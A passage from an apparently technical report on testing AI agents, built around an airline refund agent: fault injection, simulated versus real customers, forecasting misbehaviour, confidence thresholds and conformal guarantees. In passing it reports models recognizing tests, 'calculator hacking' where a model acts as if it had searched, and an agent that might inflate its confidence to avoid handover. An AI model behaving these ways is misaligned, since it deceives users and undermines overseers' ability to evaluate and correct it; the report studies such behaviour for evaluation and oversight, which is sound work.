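Other studies from 2026 inject faults that the agent may not notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses *silent corruption*, in which the tool call succeeds but returns a value of the right type with the wrong content. The testing software changes a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field. For example, a $400 fare might become $520, and the refund agent would promise the customer too much.

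That study also shows why testers have to record whether each planned fault occurred. Timeouts and corruption occurred in 99% and 97% of the trials where they were planned. Missing tools occurred in only 71% and changed data formats in 74%, because those faults occur only when the agent calls a particular tool. If missing tools lowered the average success rate by 20 percentage points across all the trials where they were planned, the drop in the trials they affected would be 20 / 0.71, or 28 points. The faults also came at different times, typically at step 2 for timeouts and corruption and at step 5 for the other two, so a difference in damage could reflect the timing as well as the type of fault. *SSCBench* (2026) is about the broader problem of when such tests count as valid evidence.

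*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) adds out-of-date information and contradictory evidence. The refund agent might get a flight status from that morning, or conflicting records from two systems about whether the flight was cancelled. Each eligible step has the same chance of a fault, from 0 to 50%, so a long task can have several. At 30%, a run with six eligible steps has an 88% chance of at least one fault and a 58% chance of at least two. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, also increases faults and task changes in stages, which can show when an agent starts to fail.

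Testers can also introduce a fault into the agent's own action. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces a value in a tool call with one that is valid but wrong, then compares the result with an undisturbed run of the same task. For the refund agent, the wrong value could be a real reservation number for another trip, which the cancellation tool would accept.

### Why an error message is easier to handle

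An error message is useful evidence because a working tool rarely produces one. After any reply, the odds that the tool is faulty are

odds after the reply = odds before × Pr(reply | faulty tool) / Pr(reply | working tool)

Suppose 2% of reservation lookups return a wrong booking time. The reply "booked 20 hours ago" is about as likely from a faulty lookup as from a working one, so the chance of a fault stays at about 2%. The reply "request timed out" is far more likely from a faulty lookup, so the agent can be almost certain that something went wrong.

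The agent can retry after a timeout, but it has little reason to question a believable booking time. To catch wrong times, it would have to compare every lookup with a second source, such as the payment record, and 49 of 50 checks would find no error. That might be worthwhile before issuing a refund but not before answering a question about baggage. The second source also has to be independent, since a copy of the faulty record would contain the same error. The agent's confidence is unlikely to reveal the error, because its later actions can be as consistent with a wrong value from a tool as with its own early mistakes.

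After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the action went through. If the airline's system paid the refund and only the reply got lost, a retry could pay the customer twice. Engineers prevent this by giving each request a unique number so that the system ignores repeats, a property called idempotency. This protects the money but doesn't repair the rest of the task, and the agent might still tell the customer that her refund failed. The title of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' actions, reflects this distinction.

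### When another agent malfunctions

Agents that work together can pass on believable errors. Rabanser and colleagues point out that one agent can make something up that the next accepts as a premise. They add that agents often share training data and so tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting among them a weaker safeguard. MAS-FIRE, which *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* cites, injects faults into multi-agent systems.

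The airline should run such a test because both broken agents and shared mistakes can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three agents vote on each refund, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving one that the policy forbids. The majority then approves 10.4% of forbidden refunds. If one agent breaks and approves everything, a forbidden refund is approved whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the rate is 20% even when none of them is broken.

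The airline could require all three agents to approve a refund. If the agents made mistakes independently, it would approve 0.8% of forbidden refunds normally and 4% when one agent was broken and approved everything. But a broken agent that rejected everything would block every legitimate refund. Tests of the system therefore have to include both an agent that wrongly approves refunds and one that wrongly refuses them.

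## How closely simulated users and systems match real ones

An agent's score in these tests predicts how it will handle real refunds only if the simulated customers and systems behave like real ones. In early 2026, two research groups tested the simulated customers by having people play the same role in *τ-bench* tasks. The simulated customers were more polite and cooperative than people, and testing with them often gave a misleading estimate of how well an agent would do.

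### People in place of simulated users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the agent five times on each candidate with GPT-4o as the simulated user, then took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, each following written instructions for four tasks.

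The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. Its success rate with the simulated user was 50% by design, because the tasks were chosen so that their simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six difficulty levels, calculated like an expected calibration error (ECE), was 15.1 percentage points.

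The result for the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated, because the study used the same five runs to set each task's difficulty and to measure its simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and the study would then record it as 0%. Such chance failures don't explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks, but each level had three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of it.

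The gap between simulated and real results also depended on who was playing the customer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated results were off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The next table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

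| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, and so could some of the differences in the last column. With about 40 people per group, each difficulty level has only about 27 conversations, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points.

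Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed simulated conversations and 45 failed human ones to see who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was usually to blame. An airline that relied on simulation might therefore spend its time fixing tool calls when its real problem is misunderstandings. But the human participants were acting from a script, and real customers are less likely to forget what they want.

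Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent ran on GPT-5.2. To compare a behaviour, they took its rate among simulated users, M, and its rate among people, H, and computed

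similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the rates are equal. The table applies the formula to some of the rates reported for GPT-4o as the simulated user.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| Switching to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

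Zhou and colleagues combined such scores with comparisons of ratings and success rates into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with a person as the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customer volunteers everything the agent needs and stays calm when the agent makes mistakes.

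However, a simulated user can sound unlike a customer and still lead to similar results. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the average gap in success between GPT-4o as the simulated user and real people was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. Other simulated users had larger gaps, up to 22 points among the 16 that the paper reports in detail.

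An agent's lower success rate with a simulated user doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes work in which models trained on real users' messages made assistants look substantially worse, and presents this as exposing hidden weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent also succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to simulate users or behave in a human-like way than it did with people. But these models had trouble following the role instructions, and some conversations began with the "customer" introducing itself as a customer service agent.

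Changing a simulated user's instructions might bring it closer to real users, but it can also make the match worse. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups it represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

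Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An airline needs both the automatic check and customers' judgments, because some of the benchmark's answers are wrong and customers can be wrong too. A customer who gets a refund the policy forbids will be pleased, and one who is correctly refused may call the conversation a failure.

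### Why obedience is not realism

A simulated user can also spoil a test by ignoring its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with the same GPT-5.5 agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into a checklist, usually of four to eight items, and graded the conversations against it. One common item was to withhold information until the agent asks for it. The obedience score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user met every item.

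| Simulated user | Obedience | Agent's success, all tasks | Agent's success, airline | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | 88% | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | 84% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | 88% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | 88% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | 80% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | 92% | $0.025 |
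| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | 64% | $0.014 |

Changing only the simulated user moved the agent's success rate by 15 points overall and by 28 on the airline tasks. The agent's highest and lowest airline scores came from tests with the two user models that were worst at following instructions, so an operator can't tell from the agent's results whether a simulated user is following its instructions.

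Violations appeared in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common violation was giving information too early, which lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average. But in successful runs it led the agent to make about one fewer tool call, so the agent passed without doing all the information-gathering the task was meant to test. Straying from the goal was rarer but lowered the success rate by 52 points. One simulated phone customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode without doing so, and the agent still passed.

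The marking can also miss mistakes by the simulated user. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user skipped an action it was supposed to take on the phone, and 23 of those conversations still met every item on the checklist.

Jain and Sandhu point out that obedience is different from realism. A simulated user could follow every instruction and still be far more patient and articulate than most customers. A real customer might break the rules by putting her name and phone number in her first message, or by giving up halfway. The airline can therefore use the obedience score to check whether a test ran as designed, but it needs a comparison with real people to learn whether the design resembles its customers.

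Methods for checking realism can also miss serious problems. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged simulated users in ten ways, for example by making them approve broken work or stop early. They then checked whether the scores from four existing evaluation methods fell. Three methods detected five or six of the ten problems, and the one adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. None of the four detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then designed a method that detected all ten problems. The tasks involved building things such as apps and games, so the existing methods might do better on customer service.

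### How accurately models simulate a system

Simulated software is easier to check than a simulated customer, because an action in a given situation has one correct result. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models could play the software by predicting that result, using 400 single actions from 167 simulated workplaces. Each model received the current records, the agent's tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

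The models left the records unchanged at least 99% of the time when an action should have changed nothing, but they got all the changes right only 10% to 23% of the time when it should have changed something. In a second test, with 100 actions for each number of changes, accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes rose.

| Changes to the records | Actions predicted exactly, range across seven models |
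|---|---|
| 0 | 98% to 100% |
| 1 | 53% to 81% |
| 2 | 22% to 39% |
| 3 | 0% to 30% |
| 5 | 1% to 6% |
| 7 | 6% to 24% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive actions, such as blocking a week of dates in a calendar. A refund is harder, since it might change the reservation's status, the number of free seats, the payment record and the customer's balance in different ways.

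The agent would not notice many of the errors. When an action required three or more changes and the models predicted the records incorrectly, four of them still predicted the tool's reply exactly in 50% to 64% of cases. The refund agent might read that the trip is cancelled, then look it up later and find it still active. Models also made up rules, as OccuBench's simulators did. Three of them rejected valid wildlife records because they treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid.

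A single wrong value makes the whole prediction count as wrong. In 23% to 28% of the failures on actions with three or more changes, the correct answer included a value such as the exact time, which a model can't know without running the code. But even if all those failures were counted as correct, the six models with published figures would still have got 58% to 70% of these actions wrong. Letting the models reason before predicting barely helped.

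Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct records before every action, so their results don't show how errors build up over a long test. A simple model can. Suppose the simulator corrupts a fact that matters to the task in a share e of the agent's actions, independently each time, and never repairs it. The chance that the simulation is still sound after n actions is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a simulator has an independent 1% chance of making an error on each action, the chance that a run is error-free is 96% after 4 actions, 85% after 16 and 55% after 60. OccuBench's tasks take about 16 tool calls on average, so an agent that would complete 90% of them with a real system could score as low as 0.90 × 0.85 = 77% if every run with a simulator error counted as a failure. Simulator errors may therefore explain why an agent seems to get worse on long tasks. They can also help an agent, for example if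 the simulator allows a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

An airline can avoid much of this by keeping its test records in a real database and using a language model only for parts it can't reproduce.

### Comparing simulated scores with live results

Few published studies compare an agent's simulated scores with its results after deployment. One of the most relevant, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), comes from Nubank, a bank whose agents handle customers' questions about their cards. It compares 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four versions of an agent that the bank had deployed. A language model scored both sets on five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The versions' simulated and real scores were highly correlated.

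This is limited evidence, because random scores would put four versions in the right order one time in 24. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

Nubank then used simulation to choose what to test on real customers. It tried 29 configurations of open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and put the best one into a live trial against the existing model. The share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The trial shows that simulation can help find a better agent, but the bank didn't try the rejected configurations on customers, so it's unknown how many of them were good.

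*DIAL* (2025) covers more systems, comparing how often problems occurred in simulated and real conversations for 14 chatbot configurations. It reports a correlation of 0.83 for the best of several simulated users, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.94. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares five AI interviewers in simulated studies and studies with people, and finds correlations of at least 0.74 between the two on 10 of 12 measures. The studies with people were research studies rather than deployments.

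OpenAI has tried forecasting a new model's misbehaviour from real conversations instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they made the same count on the new model's conversations with real users.

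When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. In the cases where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer only learns which those are after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real one was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

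Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less. However, all the models in the study came from one series, and a bigger change in what a model can do might be harder to forecast.

Replaying an agent's work also requires simulated tools, because the new model might otherwise change live systems. Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's staff. Another model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, and at first it mistook simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only access to other services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close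 to the 50% expected if that model could not tell the two apart.

An airline could replay its own customer conversations in the same way, which would keep the customers' real wording, including the rudeness and typos that simulated users tend to lack. But the method tests only the agent's next turn, so it can't show how a customer would react if the new agent asked a different question. OpenAI also acknowledges that labs usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of older chats, they correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave more often.

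Some models can also recognize that they are being tested, and may behave differently if they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations. These figures measure how well the model recognizes tests when asked, not how often it changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also reports that leading models can often recognize tests, but finds that the choice of real conversations used for comparison can change which model seems best at recognizing them.

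### What an imperfect simulator can still show

Alcobaça and colleagues argue that a simulator can be useful without exactly matching live results when the aim is to find differences large enough to affect a decision. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, but want people to check any claim about real users.

Simulation is best at exposing faults. One clear example of the refund agent cancelling a ticket that the policy protects shows that this can happen, provided that the simulated customer and system behaved plausibly up to that point. It doesn't show how often it will happen. OpenAI's replays would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, even though a later forecast of its frequency was far too low. Finding no fault is weaker evidence, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance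 of appearing in a test of 1 million.

Simulation can also rank versions of an agent, if the simulation's errors affect them all about equally. A simulated customer who is too polite might raise every version's score by 10 points and leave the order unchanged. But a simulated customer who volunteers everything would hide the difference between a version that is good at asking for missing details and one that isn't, and the airline might choose the worse version. The airline should therefore also test with some simulated customers who reveal little, and check that the order stays the same. If two versions are only a few points apart, it should use a live trial to choose between them.

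The airline can use a simulated success rate to forecast the live one only after comparing the two. It can do this on a small sample and use the difference to correct the simulated rate. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated cases. People then play the customer in 100 of those cases, and the agent succeeds in 80, compared with 88 in simulation. The corrected estimate is 90% − 8 points = 82%. If the agent succeeded only in simulation in 12 cases and only with people in 4, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to reject the original 90% as a planning figure, but not to distinguish a live success rate of 80% from one of 85%.

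The sample also has to include the kinds of customers the airline serves. A correction based mostly on speakers of Standard American English would have been too optimistic for the AAVE speakers in Seshadri and colleagues' study. For the same reason, confidence thresholds chosen in simulation can fail on live cases.

The airline can look in its own records for the cause of a mismatch. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes two complementary checks. One replaces a single customer message in a real conversation with a simulated one and compares the two messages. The other generates whole conversations, which makes odd behaviour easier to notice, but the simulated assistant, rather than the simulated customer, may be the cause of an unrealistic conversation.

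## Choosing when the agent acts, asks or hands over

The airline now has a confidence signal and a simulated workplace in which to test it. It still has to choose a threshold, the confidence above which the agent may decide on a refund without an employee. The best threshold depends on the benefit of correct decisions and the harm from wrong ones.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right decision gains the airline g, a wrong one loses l, and handing the case to an employee is worth e. If the agent is right with probability p, letting it act is worth p × g − (1 − p) × l on average. The agent should act when this is at least e, which rearranges to

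p ≥ (e + l) / (g + l)

If a right decision is worth $10, a wrong one costs $190 and a handover is worth $4, the threshold is 194/200 = 0.97. At exactly 0.97, acting is worth $9.70 − $5.70 = $4, the same as handing over. The airline can therefore accept an error rate of up to 3%.

The value of a handover depends on the employee. A handover is worth $4 if the employee gets 99% of refunds right and their time costs $4 per case, because 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 190 − 4 = 4. If employees were right only 97% of the time, a handover would be worth nothing and the threshold would fall to 0.95. Lin and colleagues trace the simplest version of this rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, in which declining to answer carries a fixed penalty. Later methods, called learning to defer, also include the expert's error rate.

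Different decisions need different thresholds. If a wrong decision on a baggage fee costs only $30 and the other values stay the same, the agent can act when its confidence is at least 34/40 = 0.85.

The formula works only if p is the true probability of success. If cases rated 0.97 succeed 80% of the time, each one costs the airline 0.2 × 190 − 0.8 × 10 = $30 on average, whereas a handover would have gained $4. Many of the gaps measured so far between agents' stated confidence and their actual success rate are larger than the 17 percentage points in this example.

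### Setting the threshold with simulated runs

The airline can pause each simulated run just before the agent acts, record the agent's confidence, then let it act and record whether the decision was right. It needs three separate batches of runs, one to fit a correction such as Platt scaling, one to choose the threshold and one to check that choice.

The table shows invented results for a second batch of 1,000 refunds, ranked by corrected confidence. The last column adds $10 for each correct decision by the agent, subtracts $190 for each wrong one and adds $4 for each handover.

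| Cases the agent decides | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | $4,000 |
| The most confident 400 | 2 | 0.5% | $6,000 |
| The most confident 600 | 6 | 1.0% | $6,400 |
| The most confident 800 | 22 | 2.75% | $4,400 |
| All 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% | −$4,400 |

The airline does best if the agent decides 600 cases. Letting it decide 800 keeps the overall error rate below 3% but costs $2,000, because the agent gets 16 of the extra 200 cases (8%) wrong. The 3% limit therefore applies to the least confident cases the agent decides. The average error rate over all its decisions can stay below 3% even when the confidence threshold is too low.

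The third batch is necessary because the best result in the second may be partly luck. Suppose the airline tests ten agents on 100 cases each, and all ten have a true error rate of 4%. The chance that at least one of them makes no more than one error is about 60%. The third batch avoids this bias because it uses fresh runs, made after the airline has fixed the agent and threshold.

Suppose the agent decides 400 of the fresh cases and gets 4 wrong. Its observed error rate is 1%, and the 95% upper bound is about 2.3%. At any higher true rate, four or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is below 3%, so the agent passes. It would also have passed with six errors, but not with seven.

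A test of this size will often reject a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would make six errors or fewer only 31% of the time. The calculation also assumes independent runs, so 50 tasks repeated eight times provide less evidence than 400 different tasks.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases that the agent decides, and risk is its average loss on those cases. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines them for a threshold τ and a loss L as

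coverage(τ) = Pr(c ≥ τ)
risk(τ) = average of L over the cases with c ≥ τ

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the table above gives four points on the curve, from a risk of 0.5% at 40% coverage to 7.2% at full coverage.

*Proactive Service Agents* recommends reporting the risk and coverage for a range of thresholds rather than only the best one. This is useful because costs change. If a wrong refund cost $50 instead of $190, the threshold would be 54/60 = 0.90, and the airline could also let the agent decide the 200 cases with an 8% error rate. The airline could work this out without new runs.

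The curve also shows when no threshold is good enough. The agent from the start of the report was wrong on 25% of its more confident refunds, so it would have to hand over every case. Even a large improvement in ranking may not be enough. In Hathidara's tests on recorded runs, training raised the success rate of the most confident tenth of steps from 1.1–1.6 times the average to about 4.3 times. If the average were 20%, those steps would succeed about 87% of the time, still well below 97%.

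### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold by a rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. In one version, conformal risk control, the operator sets a limit α and uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong decisions by the agent in n test runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for an error on the next case. With a limit of 1%, the agent can decide 600 of the 1,000 test cases, because 7/1,001 is 0.7%, but not 800, because 23/1,001 is 2.3%.

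The agent is guaranteed to decide at most 1% of new cases wrongly, on average. That is 1% of all cases, including those it hands over, so if the agent decides 60% of cases itself, up to 1.7% of its own decisions could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all the test sets the airline might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets the error rate exceed 1%. The guarantee doesn't apply to each group of customers separately, so the agent could be wrong in 10% of cases for a tenth of customers and still meet the limit.

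*CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for agents that operate phone apps. It aims to keep the rate of harmful actions among those the agent executes below a limit the user sets.

These guarantees require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new cases and the test cases together would not change their statistical pattern. In practice, new cases have to resemble the test cases. An airline loses the guarantee if it tests with patient simulated customers and then serves impatient real ones, or if it changes its refund policy after testing.

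The steps within a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Guarantees for individual steps also weaken when combined. Lin and colleagues explain that if each of T steps has an error limit of α, the limit for the whole run can be as high as T × α. With a limit of 1% per step, the limit can reach 20% for a 20-step run and 100%, which guarantees nothing, for a 100-step run.

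*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) treats a whole run, from the request to the final answer, as one observation. The steps in a run can then depend on each other in any way, provided the runs are exchangeable. But 1,000 runs of 20 steps count as only 1,000 observations. The runs may also not be exchangeable if they affect each other, for example when one customer's rebooking takes the last seat that the next customer wanted.

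### When live conditions differ

The 2.3% bound accounts for chance in the simulated test, but not for differences between simulated and real customers. Each decision above the threshold gains $8 on average if the agent is right 99% of the time, but loses $10 on average if its accuracy with real customers is 90%.

The airline can look for such a gap before it gives the agent any authority. The agent proposes a decision on each live refund, an employee decides without seeing the proposal, and the airline compares the two decisions. After launch, it can audit a sample of the agent's decisions. It has to choose the sample at random rather than rely on complaints, because customers rarely complain about refunds they weren't owed. Suppose it checks 50 decisions a week and investigates if it finds four or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, it would have a false alarm about once in 600 weeks.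 If the rate rose to 10%, it would have a 75% chance of noticing in any given week.

If the airline wants to raise the threshold, it can use the decisions it has already audited to check how accurate the agent was above the new level. Lowering the threshold requires new runs, because the records don't show what the agent would have done in the cases it handed over.

*agent-risk* (2026) studies this problem for changes to deployed agents in general. In its command-line test environment, old records alone were not enough to make either of two decisions about a retry rule. Rerunning only the parts that the records didn't resolve led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. Telling the agent about a new handover rule would break the second assumption, since the agent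 might state higher confidence to avoid a handover.

### Rare disasters

Simulated runs provide much weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common errors. If n independent runs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, it needs about 47,000 runs in total.

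Suppose one kind of wrong action costs $1 million, perhaps because it deletes the booking database. With the same gain of $10 and handover value of $4, the threshold is 0.999994. The airline could tolerate only six errors per million actions and would need about 500,000 error-free runs to show that the agent meets this limit.

Writing hundreds of thousands of different, realistic cases may be a much bigger obstacle than paying to run them. At about 14 cents each, the price of a *τ²-bench* task with GPT-4.1, 500,000 runs would cost about $72,000. The simulation also has to contain whatever would cause the disaster. If the test database can't be deleted, no number of clean runs can show whether the agent would delete a real one.

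Irreversible actions therefore need limits that don't depend on confidence. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, in which the operator grants or withholds whole classes of action before the agent starts. The airline could deny the refund agent permission to delete records, much as Replit removed its agent's default access to live data. It could also cap refunds at $500 each and 50 per hour, which limits the loss to $25,000 an hour even if the agent is certain and wrong every time.

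Making an action reversible also helps. If the airline held each refund for an hour and caught half of the wrong ones at no extra cost, the average loss from a wrong decision would fall from $190 to $95, and the threshold would fall from 0.97 to 0.94.

### Asking for a missing fact

During a run, the agent can also ask a question instead of acting or handing over. Suppose a customer with two reservations writes "cancel my trip", and cancelling the right one gains $10 while cancelling the wrong one loses $190. If the agent picks one at random, it loses $90 on average. If asking which one the customer means costs $1 in time and annoyance and raises the chance of being right to 98%, asking is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 − 1 = $5 on average, slightly more than a handover.

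A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. If a customer wants a refund for a trip and could equally likely mean either of two, asking which one removes one bit of uncertainty and settles the case. Asking which of four meals she ordered might remove two bits, but it wouldn't affect the refund.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents report two numbers at each step to separate unclear requests from difficult tasks. The first is the agent's confidence in its next action. The second is request uncertainty, which is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification when request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

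Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on online shopping and simulated household tasks. Half of the tasks were missing details such as a colour or the object to move. If the agent asked about a missing detail, it received the full request. The comparison methods let the agent ask, but had it report only one confidence score. The table averages the results over the five models. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask.

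| Method | Shopping: F1, accuracy | Household: F1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18, 32% | 0.39, 58% |
| One score, kept in the agent's memory | 0.21, 29% | 0.50, 63% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46, 49% | 0.68, 68% |
| Always asking (calculated) | 0.67, 50% | 0.67, 50% |

Keeping the two numbers separate worked clearly better than using a single score. But because half of the requests were unclear, an agent that asked about every task would have had a higher F1 than this method on shopping and almost the same F1 on household tasks. The method was useful on household tasks, where its accuracy was well above 50%, but on shopping it chose whether to ask no better than chance.

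The threshold for asking also needs a separate test for each model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 4% of the unclear requests instead of 48%, but DeepSeek-v3.2-exp became better at choosing when to ask, and its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

The action confidence was too inaccurate to use with the threshold formula. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on all five benchmarks in the study, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.66.

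Reporting more numbers may also distract agents from their work. Average success fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.8% when the agent kept its past scores in memory, and to 27.0% when it also reported request uncertainty. Matsnev calls this capability dilution and found failed runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was clear. Distraction is a plausible cause, but each average covers only about 2,500 runs, so a drop of 1.6 points could be due to chance. Some individual drops were much larger, such as GPT-5.1's fall from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites.

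### Pausing to reflect

When the request is clear but the agent is unsure of its next action, it can reconsider before acting. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built an agent that does this only when its stated confidence is low. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts, and all of this stays in its memory. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent receives its own doubts and proposes three new actions. Each distinct action a then gets the score

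S(a) = (sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose a) / 3

If two of three proposals are to look up the reservation, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is to cancel it, with a confidence of 0.9, the lookup scores 0.50 and the cancellation 0.30. The agent takes the action with the highest score. If that score is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its recent steps, it loads the full record and reflects again.

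The table gives success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Voting among several samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence and doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection together | 74.3% | 42.9% |

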